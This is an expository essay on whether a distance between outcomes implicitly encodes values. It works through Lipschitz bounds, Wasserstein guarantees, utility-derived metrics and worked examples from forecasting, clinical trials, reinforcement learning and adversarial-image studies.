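# Whether a Ground Metric on Outcomes Already Encodes What an Agent Values

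## What is a distance between outcomes used for?

A ground metric is a rule that gives the distance between any two outcomes. Statisticians, forecasters and machine-learning researchers use ground metrics to measure how far apart two probability distributions are. They use the result to judge whether a model, a forecast or a simplified description is close enough to the truth to rely on. In practice, someone chooses the metric, and so decides whether a storm that struck 50 km from its forecast position makes the forecast nearly right or plainly wrong, and whether two patients of different ages count as similar. This raises the question of whether a person who sets the distances has also decided, perhaps without noticing, which differences between outcomes matter.

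### Outcomes, utilities and metrics

An outcome is a complete state of the world, or of the part under discussion, to which an agent can assign value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker can end up dry with free hands, dry but carrying an umbrella, or wet. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. In this example, the numbers are 10, 5 and 0. The expected utility of an act is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent performs the act. With a 60% chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

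If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice reverses. The advice therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps between utilities, not only on their order. It doesn't depend on the unit or the zero point, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which act is best.

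A metric is a function d that gives every pair of outcomes a distance of zero or more and meets three conditions, listed in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Metric*. First, d(x,y) is zero exactly when x and y are the same outcome. Second, the distance is the same in both directions, so d(x,y) = d(y,x). Third, going through another outcome is never shorter than going directly, so d(x,z) is at most d(x,y) + d(y,z). This is called the triangle inequality. Many different metrics can meet these conditions on the same set. For example, between the points (0,0) and (3,4) on graph paper, the straight-line distance is 5, the distance along the grid lines is 7, and the larger of the two coordinate gaps is 4, and all three ways of measuring are metrics. The discrete metric, which puts every two different outcomes at distance 1, would treat the walker's three outcomes as equally far apart.

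A pseudometric relaxes the first condition and may put two different outcomes at distance zero. MathWorld's *Pseudometric* gives an example in which the distance between two functions depends only on their values at 0. The sine function and its square are then at distance zero, although they differ almost everywhere else. For the walker, a pseudometric that separates only wet from dry would put the two dry outcomes, with and without an umbrella, at distance zero.

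The Lipschitz constant of a utility function u under a distance d is the smallest number L such that |u(x) − u(y)| is at most L times d(x,y) for every pair of outcomes. It is the most that utility can change per unit of distance. Under the discrete metric, the walker's original utilities have L = 10, because the widest gap, between wet and dry with free hands, is 10. Under the wet-or-dry pseudometric, no such L exists, because the two dry outcomes differ by 5 in utility but the distance between them is zero. The function u is therefore not Lipschitz under that d. Doubling all the utilities doubles L, and measuring distance in metres instead of kilometres divides L by 1,000, so whether an L of 5 is large or small depends on the units.

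### The Wasserstein guarantee

Forecasts and models usually give probabilities over outcomes, so their users need distances between distributions. The Wasserstein distance W(P,Q) is one such distance, computed from the ground metric d. If P is a unit of sand spread over the outcomes and Q is the arrangement we want, a transport plan lists how much sand to move from each outcome x to each outcome y. The plan's total is the sum of each amount times the distance d(x,y), and W(P,Q) is the smallest total of any plan.

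Suppose P and Q agree except that 0.3 of the probability sits on outcome x under P and on outcome y under Q, and that d(x,y) = 0.1. Then W(P,Q) = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. (The triangle inequality rules out a cheaper route through some third outcome.)

What makes this number useful is a guarantee about expected utility:

|expected utility under P − expected utility under Q| ≤ L × W(P,Q).

Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, prove the bound in a few lines. For any transport plan, the difference in expected utility is the average, over all the probability in the plan, of the utility where it starts minus the utility where it ends. Those two utilities differ by at most L times the distance between the outcomes, so the average difference is at most L times the plan's average distance. This holds for every plan, including the one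 with the smallest average distance. In the example, L = 5 and 0.3 of the probability moves a distance of 0.1, so an agent who relies on Q when P is the truth misjudges expected utility by at most 5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.15.

The guarantee cannot be improved without knowing more about the utility function, because the error is exactly 0.15 if u differs by 0.5 between x and y. The same kind of guarantee is the best possible in general because of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, a theorem that Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) use throughout *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. By this theorem, W(P,Q) equals the largest difference between P and Q in the expected value of any function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

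An agent who then chooses an act may overrate that act and underrate the best one passed over. If the bound L applies to the utility function for every available act, each error is at most L × W, so the chosen act falls short of the best by at most 2 × L × W, or 0.30 in the example. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) proves a version for a cautious agent, who prepares for the worst distribution within some radius ε of the approximate one. If the true distribution lies within that radius, the shortfall is at most L(ε + r), where r is any bound on the distance between the approximate and true distributions.

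Errors can also pile up over time. Asadi and colleagues study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward, here with the help of a model that predicts the next state of its environment. They call a model Δ-accurate if the Wasserstein distance between its predicted next state and the real one is at most Δ, whatever the current state and action. For a fixed course of action, the model's estimate of total future reward is then off by at most

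γ · K_R · Δ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK)).

Here γ is the discount factor applied to reward for each step of delay, K_R is the Lipschitz constant of the reward, and K limits how far one step can move two nearby states apart. The result holds for K below one half. With K_R = 5 and Δ = 0.03 as before, and with γ = 0.9 and K = 0.4, the bound is about 2.1. An error worth at most 0.15 in a single step can therefore be worth up to about fourteen times as much in the long run, which is one reason to set the threshold Δ with care.

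### What counts as a small error

No useful model is exactly right, so people accept a model when its error falls below some threshold, such as Asadi and colleagues' Δ. Engineers also have to decide when a digital twin, a simulation that tracks a particular factory or machine, is accurate enough. *Subtrace-Conditional Validation of Simulation Models and Digital Twins* (2026) offers a test that turns the comparison between the real system and the simulation into scores. If the model is right, the scores should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test measures their Wasserstein distance from that even spread. Researchers also set tolerances when they use a simple causal model in place of a detailed one.

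All such thresholds are in units of the ground metric, which Cuturi and Avis (2011), in *Ground Metric Learning*, call the unique parameter of Wasserstein distances. *Ground Metric Learning on Graphs* (2019) describes the Wasserstein distance as relying on it "one could almost say exclusively". Cuturi and Avis also hold that no "universal" ground metric will suit every learning problem, even when the problems involve the same features. They are concerned with accuracy at tasks such as sorting images into classes, not ethics, but their point carries over at least to the extent that knowing what the outcomes are is not enough to determine how far apart to put them.

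Two common alternatives to the Wasserstein distance do not require an explicit choice of ground metric, but they measure a model's error poorly in an example from Asadi and colleagues. In the example, an environment shifts a state up or down at random by an amount c₁, and a model shifts it by c₂ instead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome, is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ are exactly equal. Total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event, is 1 whenever the distributions do not overlap, however small or large the model's error. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, which is what most people would mean by the size of the error. Total variation also does not really avoid choosing a ground metric, because it equals the Wasserstein distance under the discrete metric, which puts all different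 outcomes equally far apart.

Weather forecasters have had to deal with this in practice. Pathak, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Skillful Thunderstorm Forecasts Learned Directly from Observations* that if a forecast gets a storm's size and strength right but puts it 10 km from where it struck, a score that compares maps pixel by pixel counts the error twice, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. They instead score their own system, StormScope, over squares about 33 km wide. On one such score, with a nominal skill threshold of 0.5, StormScope's forecasts of moderate to heavy rain stay skilful for 160 minutes, compared with 80 for a physics-based system. Narrower squares would generally shorten both times. A tolerance of 33 km may be sensible for a regional emergency service, but a farmer with one field of ripe wheat might want a stricter one.

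The more usual measure is mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and observation (its square root is a metric on weather maps). Its penalty for a misplaced feature depends on the feature's size. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) calculates that a 50 km displacement produces 1,600 times as much error for a thunderstorm system as for a planetary wave, one of the huge atmospheric waves that circle the globe. That figure comes from an approximation for small displacements, but 50 km is already a quarter of a wavelength for the thunderstorm system. The exact formula in the same paper still gives a ratio of about 1,300.

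When developers train a forecasting model to minimise this error, the metric shapes the forecasts as well as the verdict on them. Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, work through the simplest case, a quantity with variance 1 and a forecast whose correlation with it is 0.6. If the forecast varies as much as the real quantity does, its expected squared error is 0.8. If it shrinks every departure from the average to 0.6 of its natural size, the error falls to 0.64. The best-scoring forecast is thus a muted one, and muted forecasts understate storms. Subich and colleagues wanted a loss function that "reflected our true goal", forecasts that both match the observations and keep realistic detail, so they rewrote the measure to penalise lost variation separately. Retraining the GraphCast weather model on the new measure sharpened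 its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km. (The new measure breaks the triangle inequality, so it is not strictly a metric.)

### Three things that "encodes values" can mean

The claim that these metrics encode values can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

(a) If the metric determined which outcomes are better, someone who knew only the distances between the walker's three outcomes could work out which one the walker hopes for.

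(b) The metric limits how much two outcomes may differ in utility. Once someone fixes the metric d and a value of L, the guarantee covers only utility functions that change by at most L per unit of distance. With L = 1, two outcomes at distance 0.1 may differ in utility by at most 0.1. Many utility functions meet this limit, including ones that rank the same outcomes differently, though the metric and the full set of utility functions that meet the limit with L = 1 determine each other.

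(c) The maker chose the metric because of what they care about. This is a claim about how the metric came to be, so we can't confirm it from the table of distances alone. We also have to look at what the maker was trying to do.

Kimura and Tamano's method for clinical trials shows how some of the claims can hold without others. The method lets a trial with too few patients borrow data from an earlier one, assuming that the two patient populations lie within a Wasserstein distance ρ of each other. Each data point combines a patient's background characteristics x with a result y, and the ground metric adds the distance between backgrounds to the difference |y − y′| between results. They call this additive form "deliberate". It gives the result a Lipschitz constant of 1, which they need for sharp bounds on how far the average result can drift. This is good evidence for (c), at least for the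 maker's statistical aims.

The metric also makes (b) precise. The average result in the earlier trial can differ from the current one by at most ρ, and by less near the ends of the scale. If 95% of current patients respond to treatment and ρ is 0.1, the earlier response rate can be at most 5 points higher, because it cannot exceed 100%. The metric does not help with (a), because the distances would be the same if y recorded deaths instead of recoveries.

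## What does a metric say about values, and what does it leave out?

Here, a ground metric d "permits" a utility function u if u has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 under d, meaning that no two outcomes differ in utility by more than their distance. Suppose a weather app's designer puts the walker's two dry outcomes at distance 1 from each other and each at distance 2 from getting wet. This metric permits a utility function that assigns 2 to both dry outcomes and 0 to getting wet. It does not permit one that assigns 2 to being dry with free hands and 0 to the other two outcomes, because the two dry outcomes would then differ in utility by 2 but are only 1 apart.

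### From distances to utilities and back

If the designer lost the table of distances but still knew which utility functions it permitted, they could rebuild the table from the formula

d(x,y) = the largest |u(x) − u(y)| over all permitted u.

Rieffel (1999) treats this as a known fact in *Metrics on State Spaces*, and the proof is short. By definition, no permitted u has a gap between x and y above d(x,y), so we only need to find one whose gap is exactly d(x,y). Fix x and let u(z) = d(x,z) for each outcome z. By the triangle inequality, d(x,z) is at most d(x,w) + d(w,z), so u(z) − u(w) is at most d(z,w). Swapping z and w gives the same limit on u(w) − u(z), so d permits u. Since u(x) = 0 and u(y) = d(x,y), the gap between x and y is d(x,y).

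This u describes an agent who wants to end up as far from x as possible. If x is getting wet, u is the first utility function above, which assigns 2 to both dry outcomes. The proof doesn't require different outcomes to be a positive distance apart, so it also works for pseudometrics. The formula is the special case of Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality in which P and Q each put all their probability on a single outcome.

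It follows that two different metrics never permit the same set of utility functions. If d₁(x,y) is larger than d₂(x,y) for even one pair, then the function that measures distance from x under d₁ is permitted under d₁ and not under d₂. So a metric, with L fixed at 1, carries exactly the same information as a set of utility functions, and anyone who adopts the first has adopted the second. (Rieffel's own subject is non-commutative geometry, where the distances between the most basic states usually contain too little information to recover the Lipschitz constants. For ordinary outcomes they always contain enough.)

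The designer could also have started from the other end, with a set U of utility functions that the app ought to serve. Define

d_U(x,y) = the largest |u(x) − u(y)| over all u in U,

or the supremum, the least upper bound, if U is infinite and no single gap is the largest. Provided these gaps do not grow without limit, d_U is a pseudometric. The triangle inequality holds because it holds for each u separately: |u(x) − u(z)| is at most |u(x) − u(y)| + |u(y) − u(z)|, which is at most d_U(x,y) + d_U(y,z). Two different outcomes are at distance zero when no u in U tells them apart.

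Say that d protects U with constant L if every u in U has a Lipschitz constant of at most L under d. The guarantee of an error of at most L × W(P,Q) then holds for everyone in U. This happens exactly when

d(x,y) ≥ d_U(x,y) / L for every pair of outcomes.

Every u in U has a gap of at most L × d(x,y) between x and y exactly when the largest such gap, d_U(x,y), is at most L × d(x,y). So d_U / L is the smallest distance function d that satisfies this bound for every u in U.

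Suppose U contains the walker and a companion. The walker has the original utilities of 10 for free hands, 5 for umbrella and 0 for wet. The companion, who hates carrying things and hardly minds rain, has utilities of 10, 0 and 8, in the same order.

| Pair of outcomes | Walker's gap | Companion's gap | d_U | Designer's distance | d_U ÷ distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free hands, umbrella | 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
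| Umbrella, wet | 5 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Free hands, wet | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

Under the designer's metric, L = 5 is enough to protect the walker, but protecting both people takes L = 10. For a forecast with W = 0.03, that raises the guaranteed limit on the error from 0.15 to 0.30. The last column shows that the designer has put the two dry outcomes too close together for someone who minds umbrellas. Moving them to distance 2 would bring L back to 5 for both people.

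Reinforcement learning already uses a metric of the form d_U. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, compare states of an environment by their Q-values. A Q-value is the total reward, discounted for delay, that an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows a given policy. The distance between two states is the largest difference between their Q-values over all actions and policies, so every Q-function has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The functions in U here all use the same reward function and differ only in action and policy, rather than representing the values of many agents.

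Computing this distance exactly takes a lot of computation, so Le Lan and colleagues approximated it with 50 sampled policies. They tested it on 100 randomly generated environments of 200 states each, estimating the value of some states from the nearest state with a known value. A metric built only from the best policy's Q-values gave smaller errors than the one built from 50 policies. This fits the formula for d_U, because adding functions to U can only increase the distances between states, so what an agent learns about one state carries over to fewer others.

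### What the distances leave out

The gap |u(x) − u(y)| does not change if we replace u by −u. Any metric that permits the walker's utilities therefore also permits those of someone with the reverse preferences, who would rather be soaked than dry. A metric alone cannot determine which outcomes are better, which settles claim (a) from the previous section. Anyone inferring people's values from their similarity judgements needs other evidence of which outcomes they prefer.

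The same thing happens when statisticians build a distance between distributions from a class of functions. *Quotient EM under Misspecification* (2026) ensures such a distance is symmetric by requiring the class to contain the negative of each of its functions, or by adding any missing negatives.

How much we can learn about an agent's values from a metric depends on how many utility functions were used to build it. With a single utility function u, the metric is d(x,y) = |u(x) − u(y)|. The walker's distances are then 5 between free hands and umbrella, 5 between umbrella and wet, and 10 between free hands and wet. Adding a constant to u changes no distance, so we can set the utility of getting wet to 0. The utility of free hands is then 10 or −10. If it is 10, the utility of the umbrella must be 5, because −5 would put it 15 away from free hands. If it is −10, the utility of the umbrella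 must be −5. The same reasoning would fix the utility of any further outcome, so the metric determines u up to its sign and an added constant.

*Reconstruction of Integers from Pairwise Distances* (2012) deals with a harder version of this puzzle, in which the solver gets the distances without knowing which pairs they belong to. The set {2, 5, 13, 31, 44} has the same distances as its mirror image {2, 15, 33, 41, 44}. Either answer is good enough for applications such as mapping DNA, but not for identifying values, because the two answers describe people with opposite preferences.

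The recovery also depends on knowing that the metric came from a single utility function. Without that knowledge, someone given the distances 5, 5 and 10 could only say which functions they permit, including one that assigns 5 to carrying an umbrella and 0 to both other outcomes. Sometimes the distances do rule out a single utility function as their source. For any three numbers, the largest gap equals the sum of the other two, so the discrete metric on three outcomes, with distances of 1, 1 and 1, cannot have come from one utility function.

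A metric generated by two people's utilities can also permit the utilities of someone with different values. Suppose a town can build nothing, a library or a swimming pool. One resident cares only about the library and has utilities (0, 1, 0), in that order. Another cares only about the pool and has (0, 0, 1). For each pair of outcomes, the larger of the two residents' utility gaps is 1, so together they generate the discrete metric. But the discrete metric also permits (0, 1, 1), the utilities of a third resident who would be equally happy with either building. This function is the maximum of the first two at each outcome. *Happy fractals and some aspects of analysis on metric spaces* notes that if two functions have Lipschitz constants of at most L, so do their maximum and minimum.

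If we set the utility of building nothing to 0 and plot the utility of the library against that of the pool, the permitted functions fill a hexagon with corners at (1,0), (1,1), (0,1), (−1,0), (−1,−1) and (0,−1). The weighted averages of the first two residents' utilities and their opposites fill a diamond that covers two thirds of the hexagon. The third resident's utilities are at a corner of the hexagon outside the diamond, so no such average produces them.

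This makes the guarantee looser than necessary for the first two residents. Suppose the forecast is that the town will build nothing, but the town will actually toss a coin to choose between the library and the pool. Each of the two misjudges their expected utility by 0.5. The Wasserstein distance under the discrete metric is 1, because all the probability has to move a distance of 1, so the guarantee only limits the error to at most 1. That is the correct limit for the third resident, but it is twice as large as the first two need.

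Statisticians can avoid the extra allowance by skipping the ground metric and defining the distance between two distributions directly, as the largest difference in expected value over a chosen set of functions. This is called an integral probability metric, a name that *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) traces to Müller in 1997. The paper calls the chosen set the generator, and the largest set that gives the same distances between distributions the maximal generator. If the generator consists of the first two residents' utility functions, the distance in the town's case is 0.5. The third resident's expected utility differs by 1, which is more than that distance, so their utility function, (0, 1, 1), is not in the maximal generator. For total variation, which is the Wasserstein distance under the discrete metric, *First-order sensitivity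 of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019) gives the maximal generator as all functions whose highest and lowest values differ by at most 1. That set includes the third resident's function. So distances between distributions can preserve information about whose values were used to define them, even when distances between outcomes lose it.

### Why a metric alone commits no one

All of this assumed a fixed L. If L can be any finite number, a true metric on finitely many outcomes rules out no utility function. For any utility function, we can divide the utility gap between each pair of different outcomes by the distance between them. No distance is zero and there are only finitely many pairs, so there is a largest ratio, which we can use as L, though it may be very large. Le Lan and colleagues give the two extreme cases for any number of outcomes. Under the discrete metric, every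 bounded function is Lipschitz, and under a pseudometric that puts all outcomes at distance zero from each other, only constant functions are.

A commitment therefore arises only when someone sets a limit on L, and that limit means little until someone also fixes the scale of the utilities, which preferences leave free. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) uses this freedom in a method that looks for decisions that do well under every scoring of risky prospects consistent with a person's known choices. Since the scale of the scores is free, L can be any positive number, but the method does need one. Without it, the scores could grow indefinitely and the worst case might not be finite.

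To give L a meaning, we can fix the scale first. *Multistage Utility Preference Robust Optimization* (2021) sets utility to 0 at one end of the range of rewards and 1 at the other. If we likewise put each person's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1, the walker has utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the companion has 1, 0 and 0.8. Under the designer's original metric, the walker now has L = 0.5 and the companion has L = 1. (This scale treats the gap between best and worst as equally important for both of them, which is a value judgement of its own.)

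The designer can now take a position by choosing a limit on L. A limit of 1 or more excludes nobody, because no utility gap is above 1 and no distance is below 1. A limit under 0.5 excludes everyone who has any preference, because their best and worst outcomes differ by 1 in utility and are at most 2 apart. A limit of 0.7 includes the walker and excludes the companion. In general, the choice of limit matters only between 1 divided by the largest distance and 1 divided by the smallest. These two numbers are equal under the discrete metric, which is the only metric that treats all outcomes alike, apart from the choice of unit. Everyone with any preference then has L = 1.

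In practice, people rarely state a limit on L. They state an error threshold, which implies one. Suppose the designer accepts any forecast within a Wasserstein distance of 0.1 of the truth and promises that users will misjudge their expected utility by at most 0.05. That promise is guaranteed only for users with L of at most 0.5. This includes the walker, but the companion could be off by 0.1. Tightening the threshold to 0.05 would cover everyone without changing the metric. Doubling every distance changes nothing if the designer also doubles the threshold, because only the product of L and the distances limits how much anyone's utilities can differ between outcomes.

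### Distances with a direction

One way to recover the lost sign is to give up symmetry. Define the one-way distance from x to y as

D(x,y) = max(0, u(y) − u(x)),

which is how much the agent gains by going from x to y, or zero if the agent gains nothing. For the walker, it is 5 from wet to umbrella, 5 from umbrella to free hands, 10 from wet to free hands, and 0 in every opposite direction. D still satisfies the triangle inequality, and mathematicians call a distance of this kind a quasi-metric.

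Daniilidis, Sepulcre and Venegas (2020), in *Asymmetric free spaces and canonical asymmetrizations*, show where the direction comes from. They take an ordinary metric, restrict the permitted functions to a family that need not contain the negative of each member, and define the distance from x to y as the largest value of u(y) − u(x) over the functions u that remain. On a number line, if only functions that never decrease remain, the distance from x to y is max(0, y − x). If the outcomes are sums of money, this restriction amounts to assuming that nobody prefers less. Under a weaker assumption, the distance back can be shorter without being zero. If the family consists of all permitted functions that equal 0 at 0 and are never negative, the distance from 1 to 10 is 9 and the distance back is 1.

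The Lipschitz condition for a quasi-metric D requires u(y) − u(x) to be at most L × D(x,y) for every x and y. *Pointwise semi-Lipschitz functions and Banach-Stone theorems* (2024) calls functions that meet this condition semi-Lipschitz. The walker's u meets it with L = 1. The function −u fails for every L, because going from free hands to wet raises −u by 10 and the distance in that direction is zero.

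The one-way distance has direction only because we built it from the utility function. The difference D(x,y) − D(y,x) equals u(y) − u(x), so anyone with the table of distances can recover u up to an added constant. A designer who supplies D has therefore also specified the walker's utilities, up to that constant. Adding the two directions gives the ordinary metric, |u(y) − u(x)|, which no longer shows which outcome has the higher utility.

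For a set U, we can define the one-way distance from x to y as the largest value of max(0, u(y) − u(x)) over all u in U. This is zero exactly when nobody in U prefers y to x. In the town, the distance from the library to building nothing is zero for the first two residents, because neither would gain from the change. The distance between the library and the pool is 1 in both directions, because the two residents disagree about which is better. Unlike the symmetric d_U, the one-way distance shows which rankings are unanimous.

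### Reading the Lipschitz condition from choices

So far the utilities have been given, but we usually see what people choose, not their utilities. It would therefore help to know what a Lipschitz constant means for someone's choices. *Lipschitz Bernoulli Utility Functions* (Ok and Weaver, 2021) gives an answer for choices between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes.

Their axiom concerns how much it takes to reverse a preference. Suppose a person prefers lottery p to lottery q. Now mix in two other lotteries: with probability λ, the person gets p′ in place of p, or q′ in place of q. If q′ is much better than p′ and λ is large enough, the person may switch to the q side. The axiom requires that for each such p and q there is a number K above zero such that, whatever p′ and q′ are, the person does not switch as long as

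λ < K / (K + W(p′,q′)).

Ok and Weaver explain K through odds. At even odds (λ = 1/2), the person does not switch if p′ and q′ are less than K apart. If they are less than 2K apart, the person may switch at even odds but does not switch when the odds are 2 to 1 in favour of the original lotteries. The distance limit grows in proportion to these odds.

Anyone who maximises the expected value of a utility function with Lipschitz constant L satisfies the axiom. Let K be the difference in expected utility between p and q, divided by L. The original lotteries give the p side an advantage of (1 − λ) × K × L in expected utility. Mixing in p′ and q′ can reduce this advantage by at most λ × L × W(p′,q′), and the condition on λ ensures that the reduction is smaller than the advantage. For example, the walker's utility is 5 higher with an umbrella than when getting wet, and L = 5 under the designer's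 metric, so K = 1. Let p′ be getting wet and q′ be staying dry with free hands, which are 2 apart. The condition is then λ < 1/3. At exactly 1/3 the walker is indifferent, because both sides have an expected utility of about 3.3.

Ok and Weaver's main theorem includes the converse. It also assumes the independence axiom of standard decision theory, under which a person who prefers p to q still does when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. A person who can rank all lotteries satisfies both axioms if and only if they maximise the expected value of some Lipschitz utility function. If the person cannot rank every pair, the theorem gives a set of Lipschitz functions, and p is at least as good as q when every function in the set has at least as high an expected value under p as under q. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025)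 reaches a related result in machine learning. If a numerical objective for distributions of reward is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures, it must be the expected value of a Lipschitz function.

The theorem guarantees that a Lipschitz constant L exists but does not give its size. Ok and Weaver divide each utility function by its Lipschitz constant, which makes every constant 1 without changing the preferences. A complete set of choices between lotteries determines the direction of a utility function but not its scale. A metric built from one utility function does determine the scale, but it would be the same if every preference were reversed.

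A person violates the axiom only if they keep reversing a preference as the difference that causes the reversal shrinks towards zero. Suppose a student cares only about reaching the pass mark of 50 in an exam, where marks can take any value and the distance between two results is the difference in marks. The student prefers p, a coin toss between 60 and 40, to q, a certain 40. Now mix p with p′, a mark of 49.9, and q with q′, a mark of 50, both at even odds. The q side now has a 50% chance of a pass and the p side only 25%, so the student switches, which shows that K is at most 0.1. Replacing 49.9 with 49.99 lowers the limit to 0.01, and 49.999 lowers it to 0.001. Some K above zero remains possible unless the student would keep switching however close p′ came to 50.

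No finite record of choices can establish that, and Ok and Weaver remark in a footnote that axioms of this type can never be tested in real life. When there are finitely many outcomes and the metric is a true one, every utility function has some Lipschitz constant L, so nobody who maximises expected utility violates the axiom.

One observed choice can be enough to refute a claim if someone names the constant beforehand. If a researcher had claimed that K was at least 1 mark for the student's first pair of lotteries, the switch at 49.9 would have refuted it. An older axiom, L-Continuity, comes closer to this by using one constant for all comparisons. It goes back to *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007), which found that an earlier theorem about choices between menus of options was false without an extra axiom of this kind. *Scrutiny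 and Conservatism* (2026) shows that a suitable constant is L/D, where D is the difference in utility between a better and a worse menu. Doubling every utility doubles both L and D, so this constant does not depend on the scale. The axiom itself still requires only that some constant exist, so a single choice can violate it only after someone has fixed the constant and the two menus.

Ok and Weaver assume a true metric. Their condition gives a different result if we apply it to a pseudometric that separates only wet from dry. Let p and p′ both be dry with an umbrella, q be wet, and q′ be dry with free hands. The distance between p′ and q′ is zero, so the limit on λ is K/K = 1 whatever K is, and the walker may not switch from the p side to the q side at any λ below 1. With λ = 0.6, the p side is an umbrella for certain, and the q side is a 60% chance of staying dry with free hands and a 40%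 chance of getting wet. The walker's expected utility is 5 for the p side and 6 for the q side. So a walker violates the axiom by making the ordinary choices to take an umbrella when rain is certain and leave it at home when the chance of rain is 40%.

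## How can the same values vary gently under one metric and sharply under another?

A Lipschitz constant depends on the metric as much as on the utilities, so one person's values can have a small L under one metric and a large L under another. The following example, in which all the numbers are stipulated, shows why that matters.

A camera films a bedroom, and a model reports what has happened there. In outcome A, a person is asleep. In outcome B, the same person is dead in the same posture. In outcome C, the person is asleep and someone has repainted the walls. The utilities are 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.99 for C. A pixel metric compares images of the room point by point, so it puts A very close to B and far from C. A semantic metric compares what is happening in the room.

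| Pair | Utility gap | Pixel distance | Gap ÷ pixel distance | Semantic distance | Gap ÷ semantic distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| A, C | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B, C | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.62 | 0.85 | 1.16 |

L is the largest ratio for each metric, so it is 50 under the pixel metric and 1.25 under the semantic one. Units don't fully explain the difference, because L times the largest distance in the table, which doesn't depend on the unit of distance, is 30.5 for the pixel metric and 1.06 for the semantic one. This product can't be below 1 here, because the best and worst outcomes differ by 1 in utility, so these utilities vary almost as gently as possible under the semantic metric.

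### Where the harm enters

Suppose a developer accepts any model whose Wasserstein distance from the truth is at most 0.01. The person has died, but a model gives A and B equal probabilities, so correcting it means moving half the probability from A to B. Under the pixel metric, the model's distance from the truth is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, so it passes, and anyone who relies on it overestimates expected utility by 0.5. Under the semantic metric, the distance is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it fails. A model that passes under the semantic metric can wrongly put at most 1.25% of the probability on A (0.01 ÷ 0.8), which limits the overestimate to 0.0125.

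Under both metrics, the Wasserstein guarantee limits the error to L × W, which is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 for the pixel metric and 1.25 × 0.01 = 0.0125 for the semantic one. The problem arises when the developer picks 0.01 because it sounds small, without working out L, which requires knowing the utilities.

The developer could also limit the loss to 0.0125 by keeping the pixel metric and tightening the threshold to 0.00025. But the pixel metric puts new paint 30 times as far from A as death, and no threshold changes that ratio. The tighter threshold lets a model mistake A for C at most once in 2,400 times, so the developer would have to reject a model that is always right about whether the person is alive but gets the paint wrong one night in a thousand. The semantic metric with the original threshold allows the paint mistake 10% of the time, which results in a loss of 0.001.

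If the developer picks the model with the smallest pixel error, they have no threshold to tighten. Suppose the person is asleep. One model gives a 50% probability of death, and another gives a 5% probability of new paint. Their pixel errors are 0.01 and 0.03, so the developer picks the first, although its error in expected utility is 1,000 times as large.

### What a few pixels can change

The pixel distances in the example are invented, but there is good evidence that small pixel changes can alter what an image shows. Much of it comes from work on adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier name the wrong object. The usual defence is to train the classifier to give the same answer for every image within some pixel distance of a training image. This makes sense only if no change of that size alters what the image shows to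 people.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested that assumption on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They wrote a program that takes a digit, finds the closest image of a different digit after small shifts and rotations, and changes the first image to look more like the second. They also altered some digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. They counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of these people agreed on a new label.

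Changing about 26 of the 784 pixels was enough for 55 of 100 digits. In another version, the program could change every pixel, but each by no more than a set fraction of the range from black to white. It succeeded for 21% of digits with a limit of 0.3 and 37% with a limit of 0.4. Changes made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

One of the tested classifiers had a proof that its accuracy would stay at 87% or more under any change within the 0.4 limit. On the program's 100 altered digits, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but accuracy in the proof meant matching the original label, even when people saw a different digit after the change.

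Tramèr and colleagues argue that changing the limit cannot solve this, for much the same reason that tightening the threshold did not fix the pixel metric in the bedroom. If the limit is small, the classifier may still react to larger changes that mean nothing, and if it is large, the classifier ignores changes that turn one digit into another. In their example, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple moves the image the same pixel distance as random noise that is invisible.

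Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found that small changes to photographs of animals can strongly affect which animal people see. They designed the changes using networks trained with the defence described above, and kept them well below the typical distance between two natural photographs. Viewers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers did not name the original animal. When the changes were aimed at a particular other animal, viewers chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Changes of the same size designed with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it matters.

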